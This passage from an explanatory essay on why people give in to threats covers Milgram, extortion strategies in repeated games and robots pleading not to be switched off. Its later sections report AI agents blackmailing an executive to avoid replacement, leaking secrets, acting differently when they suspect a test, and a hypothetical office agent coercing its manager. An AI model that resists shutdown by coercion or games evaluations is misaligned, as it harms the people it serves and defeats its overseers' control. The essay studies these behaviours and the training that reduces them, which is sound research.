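Silence matters because other people can change each part of the calculation. A friend may know that many such threats are bluffs, which lowers *p*, or that payment rarely ends the matter, which raises *q*. Relatives who hear the secret from the victim may take it better than she feared, which lowers *H*. A victim who tells no one has only her own estimates and whatever the threatener tells her.

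These fears are reasonable, since perpetrators in the New Hampshire survey carried out their threats in 45% of cases. Social exclusion can also frighten someone more than physical danger does. Ferrara and colleagues describe a pregnant woman in Namibia who said she would rather her baby die than take a drug that could protect it from HIV, because she feared that taking it would make them both outcasts. Nobody has run an experiment in which some blackmail victims have to keep quiet and others don't, so we can't tell how much silence contributes to their compliance. The most frightened victims may be the most likely both to comply and to tell no one.

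### Small demands that grow

People who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser showed this in California in 1966 by asking homeowners to put a large, ugly road safety sign on their lawns. About 17% of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those who had already accepted a tiny sign on the same subject. Freedman and Fraser thought that agreeing once leads people to see themselves as the sort of person who agrees to such requests.

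That explanation suits polite requests better than threats, but demands can also grow for a simpler reason. Suppose that complying lowers the manager's chance of disclosure from 30% to 15%, an expected saving of $15,000, and that the agent asks for $4,000. She pays. When the agent asks again, she can't recover the first payment, and paying another $4,000 still seems to save her $15,000. After five demands she has paid $20,000 for protection that was worth $15,000 to her, though each payment looked sensible when she made it. Her mistake was to treat each demand as the last, when the second should have led her to raise her estimate of *q*.

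Giving in can also increase the threatener's leverage. A sextortion victim who sends more images to keep the first one private gives the blackmailer more to release. In Ray and Henry's review, one study of posts on a Reddit forum for victims found that compliance often led to further demands for money. Fight the New Drug, a campaign group, cites a survey in which 68% of the victims who complied said the threats then became more frequent. Victims whose blackmailers went away after one payment may be less likely to post on a forum or answer a survey, so these findings probably overstate how often demands grow.

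### Obedience without a threat

People also do things they object to when nobody threatens them. In 1961 and 1962, Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, told volunteers that they were helping with a study of learning. Each volunteer had to give a "learner" a stronger electric shock after every mistake, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. When a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on. In the best-known version, 25 of 40 people continued to the end, even though the learner screamed and then stopped responding.

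Volunteers in Milgram's experiments faced no penalty for walking out, so they were not coerced. In the manager's calculation, *H* would be zero, yet people complied. The results therefore can't show how strongly people respond to threats, but they do suggest that people may comply with a threat partly because the person making it seems entitled to give orders.

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment, most with 40 people and some with only 20. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined the 21 in which obedience meant going to the maximum voltage. Of the 740 participants, 323 did so, or 43.6%. The famous figure of about 63% therefore describes one version, not the whole series. Eight factors independently affected the rate:

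| Factor | Share who continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Explicit orders to increase the shocks | 49% with them, 12% without |
| Consistency | 20% when two experimenters disagreed, 44% otherwise |
| Group pressure to disobey | 10% when fellow "teachers" refused, 46% otherwise |
| Indirectness | 93% when someone else pressed the switch, 41% otherwise |
| Closeness to the learner | 65% when he was out of sight and did not cry out, 30% when the participant held his hand to the plate |
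| Intimacy | 15% when the learner was a friend or relative, 44% otherwise |
| Distance from the experimenter | 33% when he left the room, 46% otherwise |
| Legitimacy | 38% when an apparent fellow volunteer took charge, 44% otherwise |

The difference for legitimacy, between 38% and 44%, could easily be chance, but once Haslam and colleagues held the other factors constant, people obeyed a fellow volunteer more than a researcher. They warn that this may be an artefact, since the versions with a fellow volunteer in charge differed in other ways too. The prestige of the setting had no detectable effect either. Milgram got similar results in a shabby office in Bridgeport, Connecticut, as on the Yale campus. Whether anyone gave a clear order mattered more. When participants could choose the voltage themselves, only one in 40 went to the maximum.

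Critics have attacked Milgram's original studies. He deceived his volunteers and caused many of them great distress. Tape recordings show that the experimenter often went well beyond the four standard prompts in the published procedure, so some participants faced more pressure than Milgram's account implies. Many also seem to have doubted that the shocks were real. Milgram's defenders cite the volunteers' trembling and sweating as evidence that they believed in the shocks, but Caspar (2021), in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, points out that people show physical signs of stress even when they know that the victim is a computer animation. Other critics think the volunteers were mainly helping with research they believed in rather than obeying. Caspar doubts that this explains everything, because refusals rose when the learner sat in the same room, even though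 the research was just as worthwhile.

The differences in obedience between versions of the experiment are harder to dismiss than the overall rate, although participants' doubts that the shocks were real may also have varied between versions. If the same pattern holds outside the laboratory, the office agent would get little obedience from a message that left the decision to the manager. She might also be less likely to obey the agent's email than a director standing at her desk. The agent might have more success with a technician who had to take only one small, indirect step. All this assumes that people grant a machine the same authority they grant a person.

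### Why people refuse

People sometimes refuse even when giving in would leave them better off. One reason is reactance, the psychologist Jack Brehm's 1966 term for the urge to defend a freedom when someone seems to be taking it away. In a 1976 experiment, James Pennebaker and Deborah Sanders put up signs against graffiti in university toilets. A stern ban signed by a senior official attracted more graffiti than a polite request from a junior one.

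Reactance is one of the defensive responses in Witte's model, and researchers noticed something like it early on. *Appeal to fear in health care* recounts that in 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach listed aggression towards the communicator among people's reactions to frightening messages. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no backfire, perhaps because a health campaign leaves its audience free to ignore it. Reactance to a threat ought to be stronger, because whoever makes it sets out to remove an option and the target knows who is responsible.

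People also turn down bargains they think are unfair. In the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and colleagues introduced in 1982, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. Rejection leaves both with nothing, so a person who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. But people reject offers of less than a fifth of the total about half the time. The game is an imperfect model of extortion because refusing also punishes the proposer. Still, it shows that people will give up money to avoid accepting treatment they resent.

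We can add this to the inequality by letting *r* stand for what it is worth to the target not to give in. She then complies when:

(*p* − *q*)*H* > *c* + *r*

Complying left the manager $5,000 better off when she expected it to lower her risk from 30% to 15%. She will still refuse if the amount she would pay for the satisfaction of not yielding to a software agent, *r*, is more than $5,000. A threatener can't easily observe *r*, so an agent that has learned from her mail exactly what she can afford may still misjudge whether she will comply.

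In moral refusal, people object to the act demanded rather than to the person demanding it. Such refusal appears to be rare in laboratories, at least when the harm is mild. In earlier studies, Caspar ordered about 800 volunteers to give real but mild shocks to another person. Only 27 disobeyed, 21 of them to spare the other person. Three more did the opposite of whatever she ordered, and three gave shocks when she had told them not to. In the same line of research, people who followed orders felt less responsible for the shocks, less guilty and less empathetic towards the person in pain than people who chose freely. Orders may therefore weaken the feelings that would lead someone to refuse.

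Far more people refused in Milgram's experiments, where the harm seemed much worse. Most of the 740 participants stopped before the end, and they were most likely to stop when they knew the victim or saw other people refuse. People are therefore likely to resist a demand to hurt someone else more than a demand for money, particularly if they know the victim.

### What compliance does to belief

A coerced person does what the threatener wants without necessarily agreeing with it. But psychologists have long suspected that acting against one's opinions can change them. In 1959, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had male students at Stanford spend an hour on dull tasks, such as repeatedly giving pegs a quarter turn. They paid some of the students either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Afterwards, the students rated how enjoyable the tasks were on a scale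 from −5 to +5. The average rating was −0.45 among those who told no lie, −0.05 among those who got $20, and +1.35 among those who got $1.

Festinger's explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two ideas that conflict. A student paid $20 could tell himself that he had lied for the money, but one paid $1 had no such excuse and reduced the discomfort by deciding that the tasks hadn't been so bad. Robert Helmreich and Barry Collins later found that low pay changed opinions more when students recorded a statement on video under their own names, but high pay changed them more when the recording was anonymous and audio only. Other researchers reported that dissonance disappears when people have no choice about taking part.

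A severe threat, like a large payment, should give people enough reason to comply without changing their attitudes. Elliot Aronson and J. Merrill Carlsmith tested this in 1963 by forbidding young children to play with an attractive toy. Both mild and severe threats kept the children away from the toy, but eight of 22 came to like it less after the mild threat, and none did after the severe one.

A 2024 replication gives reason to doubt the whole effect. David Vaidis and colleagues repeated a later experiment in the same tradition with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. Participants who wrote an essay against their own views shifted towards the position they had argued for, compared with people who wrote about something neutral. Dissonance theory predicts a larger shift when the experimenter stresses that participants are free to refuse, but this made no significant difference. Writing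 out the arguments may simply have persuaded some participants.

On either account, there is little reason to expect a manager who cancels the agent's replacement under threat to decide that replacing it was a bad idea. If she has to write a memo defending the cancellation, she might partly convince herself that it was right. Otherwise her opinion of the rival product stays the same, and she will probably try to replace the agent again once it loses its leverage.

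The table lists what strengthens and weakens each mechanism. An asterisk marks conditions supported by reasoning or indirect evidence but not tested directly.

| Mechanism | Stronger when | Weaker when |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | The harm seems serious and likely, and one act seems to prevent it | The target doubts that the act will work |
| Narrowed attention | Emotional arousal is high | The target has time to calm down* |
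| Time pressure | The message concerns a loss | The message offers a gain, or the target can check it at leisure |
| Aversion to loss | Complying means forgoing a gain*, or the harm is large but very unlikely | Complying means a certain loss and the harm is likely but not certain |
| Shame and isolation | The victim expects blame and distrusts the police or platforms | The victim tells someone who can help* |
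| Growing demands | The target treats each demand as the last* | The target counts future demands in the price* |
| Obedience to authority | Orders are explicit and the person's own part is indirect | Others refuse, authorities disagree, or the authority is absent |
| Reactance | The demand is blunt and the freedom matters to the target | The target still feels free to choose* |
| Refusal out of fairness | The terms seem insulting | The demand seems reasonable |
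| Moral refusal | The victim is close by or known to the target | The harm is mild* or someone else inflicts it |
| Change of belief | The target argues for the new position herself | A severe threat fully explains why she complied |

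## Do people respond differently when a machine applies the pressure?

The insurance manager might hate giving in to office software more than giving in to a colleague, which would raise *r*, the value she places on not yielding. Or she might mind it less, just as a jammed door annoys people less than someone holding it shut. No published experiment appears to have settled this by having a language model and a human make the same explicit threat to different people. The closest evidence comes from games in which a computer program extorts points from human players, from robots that give orders or plead, and from a few recent studies of people dealing with chatbots.

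### Extortion without words

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In the usual scoring, both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players get 1 point each. Over many rounds, however, each can reward or punish the other's earlier choices, so cooperating can earn more points than defecting.

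Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that simple strategies can let one player force an unfair split in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which game theorists had generally assumed was impossible. A player's surplus is whatever she scores above the 1 point she would get from mutual defection. An extortion strategy holds the extortioner's average surplus at a fixed multiple of the other player's. The other player can change the size of both surpluses but not their ratio.

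The table shows a strategy of this kind with a multiple of three, which a computer program plays against a human. The program defects in the first round and then bases each move only on the previous round.

| Previous round | Points (program, human) | Chance that the program cooperates next | Change from its last choice | Program's surplus minus three times the human's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | 9/13 (0.692) | −4/13 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
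| Only the program cooperated | 0, 5 | 0 | −13/13 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only the human cooperated | 5, 0 | 7/13 (0.538) | +7/13 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

If the human cooperates in every round, the program cooperates with probability 9/13 after rounds in which it cooperated and 7/13 after rounds in which it defected. If *x* is the share of rounds in which the program cooperates, then *x* = (9/13)*x* + (7/13)(1 − *x*), so *x* = 7/11. The program averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 3.727 points a round, and the human averages 3 × 7/11 = 1.909. If the human always defects instead, both get 1 point a round. Compared with that, the human's cooperation gives the program a surplus of 2.727 points and the human a surplus of 0.909, a ratio of three to one.

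The last two columns show why the ratio holds however the human plays. In every row, the change in the program's chance of cooperating is one-thirteenth of the number in the final column. Over a long game that chance can't keep rising or falling, so the changes average zero. The numbers in the final column must therefore also average zero, which means the program's average surplus is three times the human's.

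The program answers every defection with a defection, though it never announces a threat. Once both players are defecting, it keeps defecting until the human cooperates alone and takes 0 points for that round. A human who tries to raise her own score will therefore learn to cooperate more often, and the program will collect most of the gain.

Press and Dyson point out that refusing makes sense only if the extortioner might change her strategy in response. In that case the game resembles the ultimatum game, and the victim can hold out for a better split. If her strategy is fixed, the victim only loses points by holding out. A fixed strategy is a commitment in Schelling's sense, and a simple computer program has one by default.

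### When people didn't know they faced a program

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested these strategies on 60 students from a first-year biology course in Germany. Each student played 60 rounds against a program for real money. The instructions did not say whether the opponent was a person or a computer. Because the students came in groups of six, they could easily have assumed they were playing one another.

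Half the students played against an extortion program and half against a "generous" one, which always cooperated after the student had cooperated and sometimes did so even after a defection. A generous program links the two players' losses, as extortion links their gains, and takes the larger loss itself, so it never finishes ahead of the student.

The extortion programs outscored the people they played, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortion programs did. The students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extortion and 67.7% against generosity. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing generosity. Against the stronger of two extortion programs, a student who cooperated 10% less lost about 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents.

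Students facing the generous programs learned to cooperate, although those programs were just as complicated and offered a similar incentive to do so. The other students therefore probably didn't hold back because they hadn't worked out that cooperation would pay. More than half of all participants also said a wish for equality had affected their choices. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, likewise found that self-interested learning could not explain how people played when earning more conflicted with fairness.

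Some of the refusals may have come from students copying the other side's last move rather than punishing it. The students cooperated 81.1% of the time after the other side cooperated and 22.0% of the time otherwise. Extortion programs defect often, so people who copy the last move will cooperate with them less, even if they haven't noticed any unfairness.

### When people knew

*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) changed two features of that experiment. Half the participants were told that their opponent was a computer program, and half the participants played 500 rounds instead of 60. The participants were 256 students at Zhejiang University in China, divided into eight groups of 32. Each group faced either a generous program or the extortion program in the table above. Wang and colleagues give a top score of 3.727 for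 the generous program and 1.907 for the extortion program (the second should be 21/11, or about 1.909).

| What participants knew | Rounds | Which program earned more | Human cooperation with the extortion program |
|---|---|---|---|
| They faced a program | 500 | Extortion | Rose |
| They faced a program | 60 | No clear difference | No clear trend |
| Not told | 500 | Generosity | Fell |
| Not told | 60 | Generosity | No clear trend |

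The extortion program earned more than the generous one only when people knew they were playing a machine and played 500 rounds. It then averaged 2.943 points a round, compared with 2.263 for the generous program. The rate at which people cooperated with the extortion program rose from 0.563 in the first 100 rounds to 0.757 in the last 100. In the last 60 rounds the program averaged 3.127 points, more than it could have earned from constant mutual cooperation.

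Over the whole game, people cooperated with the two programs at similar rates, 68.4% for extortion and 64.5% for generosity, but the extortion program took far more from each act of cooperation. The fixed ratios imply that people facing extortion earned about 1.65 points a round and those facing generosity about 2.75. Extortion no longer discouraged people from cooperating. When participants had 500 rounds but didn't know about the machine, more time had made them less willing to cooperate with the extortioner.

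### Do people demand less fairness from machines?

Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect less fairness and reciprocity from a machine than from a person, and they cite earlier bargaining experiments in support. Their own data may also support this, because people who knew they were playing a program were more likely to cooperate after it defected than people who did not know.

But knowing that the opponent is a machine also changes what a refusal can achieve. A student who thinks she is playing a person may refuse in order to teach him a lesson, which would be pointless against a fixed program. She could care about fairness just as much in both cases and still give in to the program.

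The wording of the instructions makes the two explanations hard to separate. Wang and colleagues told the informed participants that they faced "a fixed computer program" and the others that they faced "a fixed opponent". If the second group understood that the opponent's strategy would never change, they too had no reason to try to change it by refusing to cooperate, and their lower cooperation supports the fairness explanation. It doesn't support that explanation if they took the phrase to mean the same person in every round. Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would yield in the same way to a human with a fixed strategy.

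One experiment found that people gave in to other humans once they could see a settled pattern of behaviour. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021), people played a related game with a new human partner in each round. One player could profit by cooperating often enough to be worth trusting, but not always. When partners saw only that player's last move, nobody in that role earned more than mutual cooperation would have paid. When partners saw how often the player had cooperated in the past, 34% of such players did in one version of the experiment and 59% in another. The partners had little to gain from punishing someone they would probably not meet again soon, so this result fits the view that people yield when resistance seems pointless.

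People don't cooperate more with machines in general, either. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reviews several studies in which people cooperated less when they knew they were facing an AI. In one, by Karpus and colleagues, people expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human, but cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it.

These findings can be reconciled if people follow their own interests more closely when they deal with machines. Self-interest favours exploiting a cooperative partner in a single round, but giving in to a fixed extortioner over 500 rounds. In the inequality, *r* would then be smaller when the threatener is a machine, so the manager would be more willing to give in to the office agent if doing so really reduced her risk. She would also feel less guilty about tricking it or having someone switch it off. No single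 experiment tested this whole explanation, and the main result behind it comes from one group of 32 students.

### How far the game resembles a threat

If the baseline is what two self-interested players would earn, the extortion program doesn't threaten anyone, because a player who refuses still gets that 1 point a round. On this view, the program withholds a benefit unless the human accepts a bad deal, which makes it more like a merchant with high prices than a blackmailer. The players in these games also had no job or secret to lose.

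The games also had no stated demand, so participants had to work it out from a pattern of partly random moves, and extortion won only in the games that gave them hundreds of rounds to do so. A blackmailer states his terms in one message, so his victim may understand them immediately. But she then makes only a few decisions, possibly just one, and has no time to get used to the unfairness.

The manager also has less assurance that complying will work. In the game, a human who always cooperates still gets nothing in 4 rounds out of 11, but can see over time that cooperating pays on average. The manager can't go through the blackmail 500 times to find out whether the agent keeps quiet. Unlike the students, however, she may be able to end the relationship. Wang and colleagues observe that people in this kind of game can avoid extortion only if they have some way to leave it.

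Finally, an AI agent built on a language model, unlike a fixed program, can change its demand after a refusal, and people who have bargained with chatbots know this. If the students yielded because resistance was pointless, people have more reason to resist an agent that bargains than the students had to resist the program. But the students may have yielded because machines don't owe anyone fairness, and that reason also applies to an agent.

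### Orders from a robot

The games provide little evidence about whether people grant a machine any authority. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring, Satterfield and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which participants practised finding military vehicles in blurry radar images for a test they believed would follow. A "coach" was beside them or on a video screen. The first four times a participant asked to move on to the test, the coach urged more practice, using increasingly firm scripted prompts adapted from Milgram's. The fifth request ended the session. Haring and colleagues measured how long people kept working between their first request and their fifth.

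Their first study analysed 60 people. Those with a human coach kept going for an average of 1,292 seconds, or about 22 minutes. With Nao, a small humanoid robot, the average was 574 seconds, and with a modified Roomba, a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner, it was 588. A second study with 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy produced a wider gap:

| Coach | Average time cadets kept practising |
|---|---|
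| Human | 1,656 seconds |
| Modified Roomba | 685 seconds |
| Nao | 527 seconds |
| Baxter, a humanoid robot about six feet tall | 469 seconds |

The differences among the robots were small enough to be chance. Neither a face and arms nor adult height made a robot's prompts more effective. Military training didn't noticeably increase obedience to robots either. People practised as accurately for a robot as for a human, so they were still making an effort.

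The human coaches may have had advantages besides being human. In the second study, the coach was a fourth-year cadet, while most of the participants were in their first year at an academy that teaches them to obey their seniors. The first study also excluded seven people who did not finish within the hour, possibly including some of the most obedient. Nobody practised without a coach, so we can't tell how much of the eight to eleven minutes people spent with the robots was due to the prompts. Several participants complained that the coach's feedback didn't help, and people may forgive this less readily in a machine.

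Nobody in these studies faced a penalty for stopping. The results suggest that if the office agent just told a technician to do something, it would get less compliance than a human manager, perhaps half as much or less. A threat depends less on the speaker's right to give orders, because the harm is just as bad whoever causes it, so an agent with little authority but access to the directors' inboxes could still frighten the manager.

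### A robot that asks to stay on

An agent trying to avoid being replaced might also plead. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested this kind of plea on 85 people, nearly all students. Each spent about ten minutes with a Nao robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions about their preferences. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot asked them not to and said it was scared.

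Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the plea (30%) left the robot on, compared with only one of the 42 who heard no plea. Those who switched it off hesitated for an average of 10.0 seconds after a plea and 4.7 seconds without one. Some of those who left it on said they felt sorry for it or didn't want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next, or worried about doing something wrong.

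Horstmann and colleagues expected people to find a friendly robot harder to switch off. The robot joked and talked about its birthday with half the participants and stuck to the task with the others. Its friendliness made no clear difference to how many people left it on. Among those who switched it off after a plea, people hesitated longer if it had been businesslike (14.4 seconds) than if it had been friendly (6.2 seconds), perhaps because an emotional outburst from a businesslike robot was more surprising. The plea did not measurably delay people who disliked robots.

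The robot appealed to pity and threatened nothing, so its success is closer to manipulation than to coercion. Participants would have lost nothing by leaving the robot on, yet 70% of them switched it off. People seem to set aside their pity for machines easily when a human is in charge. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment modelled on Milgram's in which every participant obeyed instructions to give a robot the strongest electric shock. The manager would lose a $10,000 bonus by keeping the agent, so its distress alone probably wouldn't persuade them.

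### People facing language models

Robots of that period followed scripts, whereas a language model can hold a conversation and adapt what it says. Anwar and Georgalos had 180 people at two British universities play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model, and told them what it was. Another 54 people played against each other. Each person played seven games, which lasted five rounds on average.

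Without chat, people cooperated with the model in 49% of rounds, even though it nearly always began by cooperating and usually punished defection at length. They cooperated in 84% of rounds when they could chat with it before each game, and in 85% when they could chat before every round. The 85% rate was about 8 points higher than among people who chatted with another person, but by the last three games the gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

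The model's messages included mild threats. Of all the messages that people and the model wrote before a game, 53.2% announced that the writer would punish defection, compared with only 10.9% of those written by people. The model must therefore have made such an announcement in about 95% of these chats. With the chat, people cooperated from the first round, whereas Wang's participants took hundreds of rounds to reach their highest level of cooperation. People may learn quickly that defection will be punished if they are told so, whereas with a program that sends no messages they can learn it only by being punished repeatedly.

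But the experiment can't show that the threats caused this effect. The same messages also proposed cooperation, promised it and explained how it would benefit both sides. The model was also offering an equal split, so nobody had to accept an unfair deal. Most participants who could chat with the model played in Lancaster, while those who couldn't played in Birmingham, so differences between the two groups of students may explain some of the gap.

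The threats were also not very reliable. Among people and models who chatted before every round, only half of the threats to punish led to punishment when the other side defected. Anwar and Georgalos's figures suggest that the model was mainly responsible, although they attribute the result to the human participants. The calculation covers 108 threats, and people in that group made only about 14.

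Other recent studies come close to answering this question. Smith and colleagues found that explicit threats worked less well than persuasion or deception, but their targets were AI agents. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) randomly assigned people to different replies when they said goodbye to a chatbot, including one in which it tried to restrain them, but the chatbot had no power to harm them.

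Experimenters could turn Anwar and Georgalos's game into a direct test without putting anyone in real danger. They could let the partner deduct some of a participant's earnings after a refusal, and randomly vary whether the partner's messages contain a threat and whether participants believe a person or a language model wrote them. They could also tell some participants that the partner's strategy is fixed and others that it can change, to find out whether people give in to machines because they expect less fairness from them or because they think resistance is useless.

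## Do AI models make threats without being told to?

AI models have often made threats that nobody asked for, at least in laboratory tests. The office agent in the insurance story is a milder version of one from a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The researchers gave each model a goal, an email account and access to an executive's secret, and let it discover that the executive was about to replace it. Many models responded with blackmail. Anthropic has since trained its own models not to do this in the test, but it is less clear how they would behave elsewhere.

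### The 2025 blackmail test

Anthropic first described the test in its system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report that accompanied the model. In June 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues extended the test to 16 models from several developers in a study called *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic's term for an AI agent taking harmful actions on its own initiative to protect itself or its goals.

*Good Models, Bad Choices*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the set-up. Each model handled email at a fictional company and had a mission to promote American industrial competitiveness. The emails showed that the company was adopting a more global outlook and would immediately replace the model with an updated version, and that the executive in charge was hiding an affair. They also indicated that the other decision makers were unavailable and would not change their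 minds if the model wrote to them. The researchers counted a reply as blackmail only if another model judged it to be attempted blackmail and an automatic search found the right email address and threatening words in it.

All 16 models blackmailed the executive at least some of the time. The table shows rates for six of them, combined from Simon Willison's note *Agentic Misalignment* and Nolan (2025), *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*.

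| Model | Developer | Share of 100 runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

These rates count only attempts at coercion, and some of the harmful messages weren't threats. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a case in which Claude sent the executive's spouse a message disguised as an automated security alert. The message would hurt the executive without offering him any way to avoid the harm.

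The models often wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was wrong. Grok 3 Beta wrote that it was "risky and unethical" but might be the most effective way to delay the shutdown.

### What raised and lowered the rates

*Good Models, Bad Choices* also describes versions of the test that gave the models no motive for blackmail. It reports that when nothing threatened the models or their goals, they behaved harmlessly, with a single exception. Their threats therefore depended on having something to gain, which meets the thin standard for having an aim.

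According to The Decoder, many models chose blackmail even without a conflict over goals, when the company was replacing them only to get better performance. Some justified this by writing that they distrusted the new model, or that their own survival was in the company's interest. We can't tell from such statements whether a model was protecting itself for its own sake or because it could not do its job after a shutdown.

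The researchers reduced blackmail, but did not eliminate it, by adding rules to the models' instructions, including one against using people's personal affairs as leverage. AlgeriaTech News reports that these rules cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. In a companion scenario, where the model could leak company secrets to a competitor, they cut the leak rate only from 96% to 75%. A firm would be wise to forbid its office agent to use blackmail, but in 2025 it could not have relied on the agent to obey.

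In one version of the experiment, Claude Opus 4 considered whether the situation was real before acting. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Opus 4 AI Blackmail Behavior Varies by Deployment Scenario* (2025). This could mean that tests understate how often models would blackmail real people. But the researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random. Careful reasoning may have made the model more likely both to spot the test and to reject blackmail, so the belief itself may explain only part of the gap.

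### Was the scenario too artificial?

An obvious objection is that the researchers left the models few other options. A real employee facing dismissal could appeal, complain, look for allies or wait, but the emails ruled out most of these responses. The scenario also put the secret, an affair, close to the motive for using it. Willison notes that Lynch and his co-authors themselves warned of a "Chekhov's gun" effect. The playwright Anton Chekhov advised that a gun on stage in the first act should go off later, and a model that has learned from stories may assume it is supposed to use the affair.

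*Good Models, Bad Choices* also objects that if it took a skilled team to get the models to behave this way, and nobody had seen it in ordinary use, then their safety training was probably working well under normal conditions.

The researchers conceded that they had closed off the ethical options on purpose, and that models generally preferred such options when they had them. Nolan quotes them as saying that real deployments usually offer "much more nuanced alternatives". But they thought that similar behaviour in models from competing companies pointed to a risk in the technology rather than a quirk of one company's training. They also observed that businesses often give agents specific objectives and a lot of private information, and asked what happens when such agents meet obstacles.

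The 96% rate comes from a test in which the model had a strong goal, knew a damaging secret about someone and had no acceptable alternative to blackmail, so the insurance firm can't use it to predict how often its office agent will blackmail someone. The result does show that the safety training of the time didn't stop models from using blackmail when nothing else seemed likely to work. The claim that such behaviour appears only in laboratories is also weaker now. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent that published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its code.

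### Did the models imitate fictional AIs?

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations for why Claude 4 models blackmailed people. Anthropic's training in good conduct might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or training for other skills might have caused it as a side effect. Or the training in good conduct might have had gaps, so that in unfamiliar situations the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text.

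They now think the gaps in training were largely responsible. Most of Claude 4's conduct training consisted of conversations in which it had no tools, so an office with an email account was a new kind of situation for it. In their view, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act. That expectation probably came from science fiction, in which many AIs behave badly.

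Three findings support this explanation. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 had the chance to sabotage cancer research, and it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This suggests that the model had learned good conduct partly as a trait of the character Claude. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on newly written stories about well-behaved AIs, which reduced misbehaviour even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Finally, misbehaviour fell during reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good outputs. Misbehaviour should have risen during that stage if the stage had caused it.

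Good examples could improve a model's conduct whatever made it behave badly, so the stories are only limited evidence that villainous AIs in the pretraining text caused the blackmail. A more direct test would be to remove those villains from the text and check whether the blackmail stopped. Kutasov and colleagues also don't know which features of the stories mattered. Many of their later stories showed an AI handling criticism calmly and setting healthy boundaries, but they think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

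Claude Opus 4's response to suspected tests also fits a little poorly with the explanation that it was playing along with a story. If it was, we might expect more blackmail when it said the situation was artificial, but there was much less. Suspecting a test may lead the model to stop continuing the story and do what it expects the examiners to approve of, rather than what the character would do.

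Even if models were imitating fiction, they could still meet that thin standard for having an aim. Fictional AIs also tend to blackmail people only when they have something to gain, so a model that imitated them accurately would stop making threats when it had nothing to gain.

### Training models not to blackmail

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on situations like those in the tests. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, then trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which the AI did not take the unethical option. Surprisingly, the model's average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15% across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

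In the original responses, the AI often ignored the unethical option and did the assigned work. Kutasov and colleagues therefore generated new responses with extra instructions that encouraged the AI to think about its values, then removed those instructions before training. In one, the AI explained that changing performance data would falsify records, and planned to object openly to an unfair measure instead. Training on responses that gave reasons like these lowered the rate to about 3%.

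| Further training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Average misbehaviour across the three tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining the unethical option | 15% |
| Similar examples that also gave ethical reasons | about 3% |
| A larger set of examples with reasons | about 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people with ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

In the last row's examples, a person faced the dilemma and asked for advice, so the AI had no goal of its own to protect and nobody to threaten. These examples resembled the blackmail test much less than the others, yet they worked as well with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document about the values it wants Claude to have. Without that final rewrite, misbehaviour was 19%.

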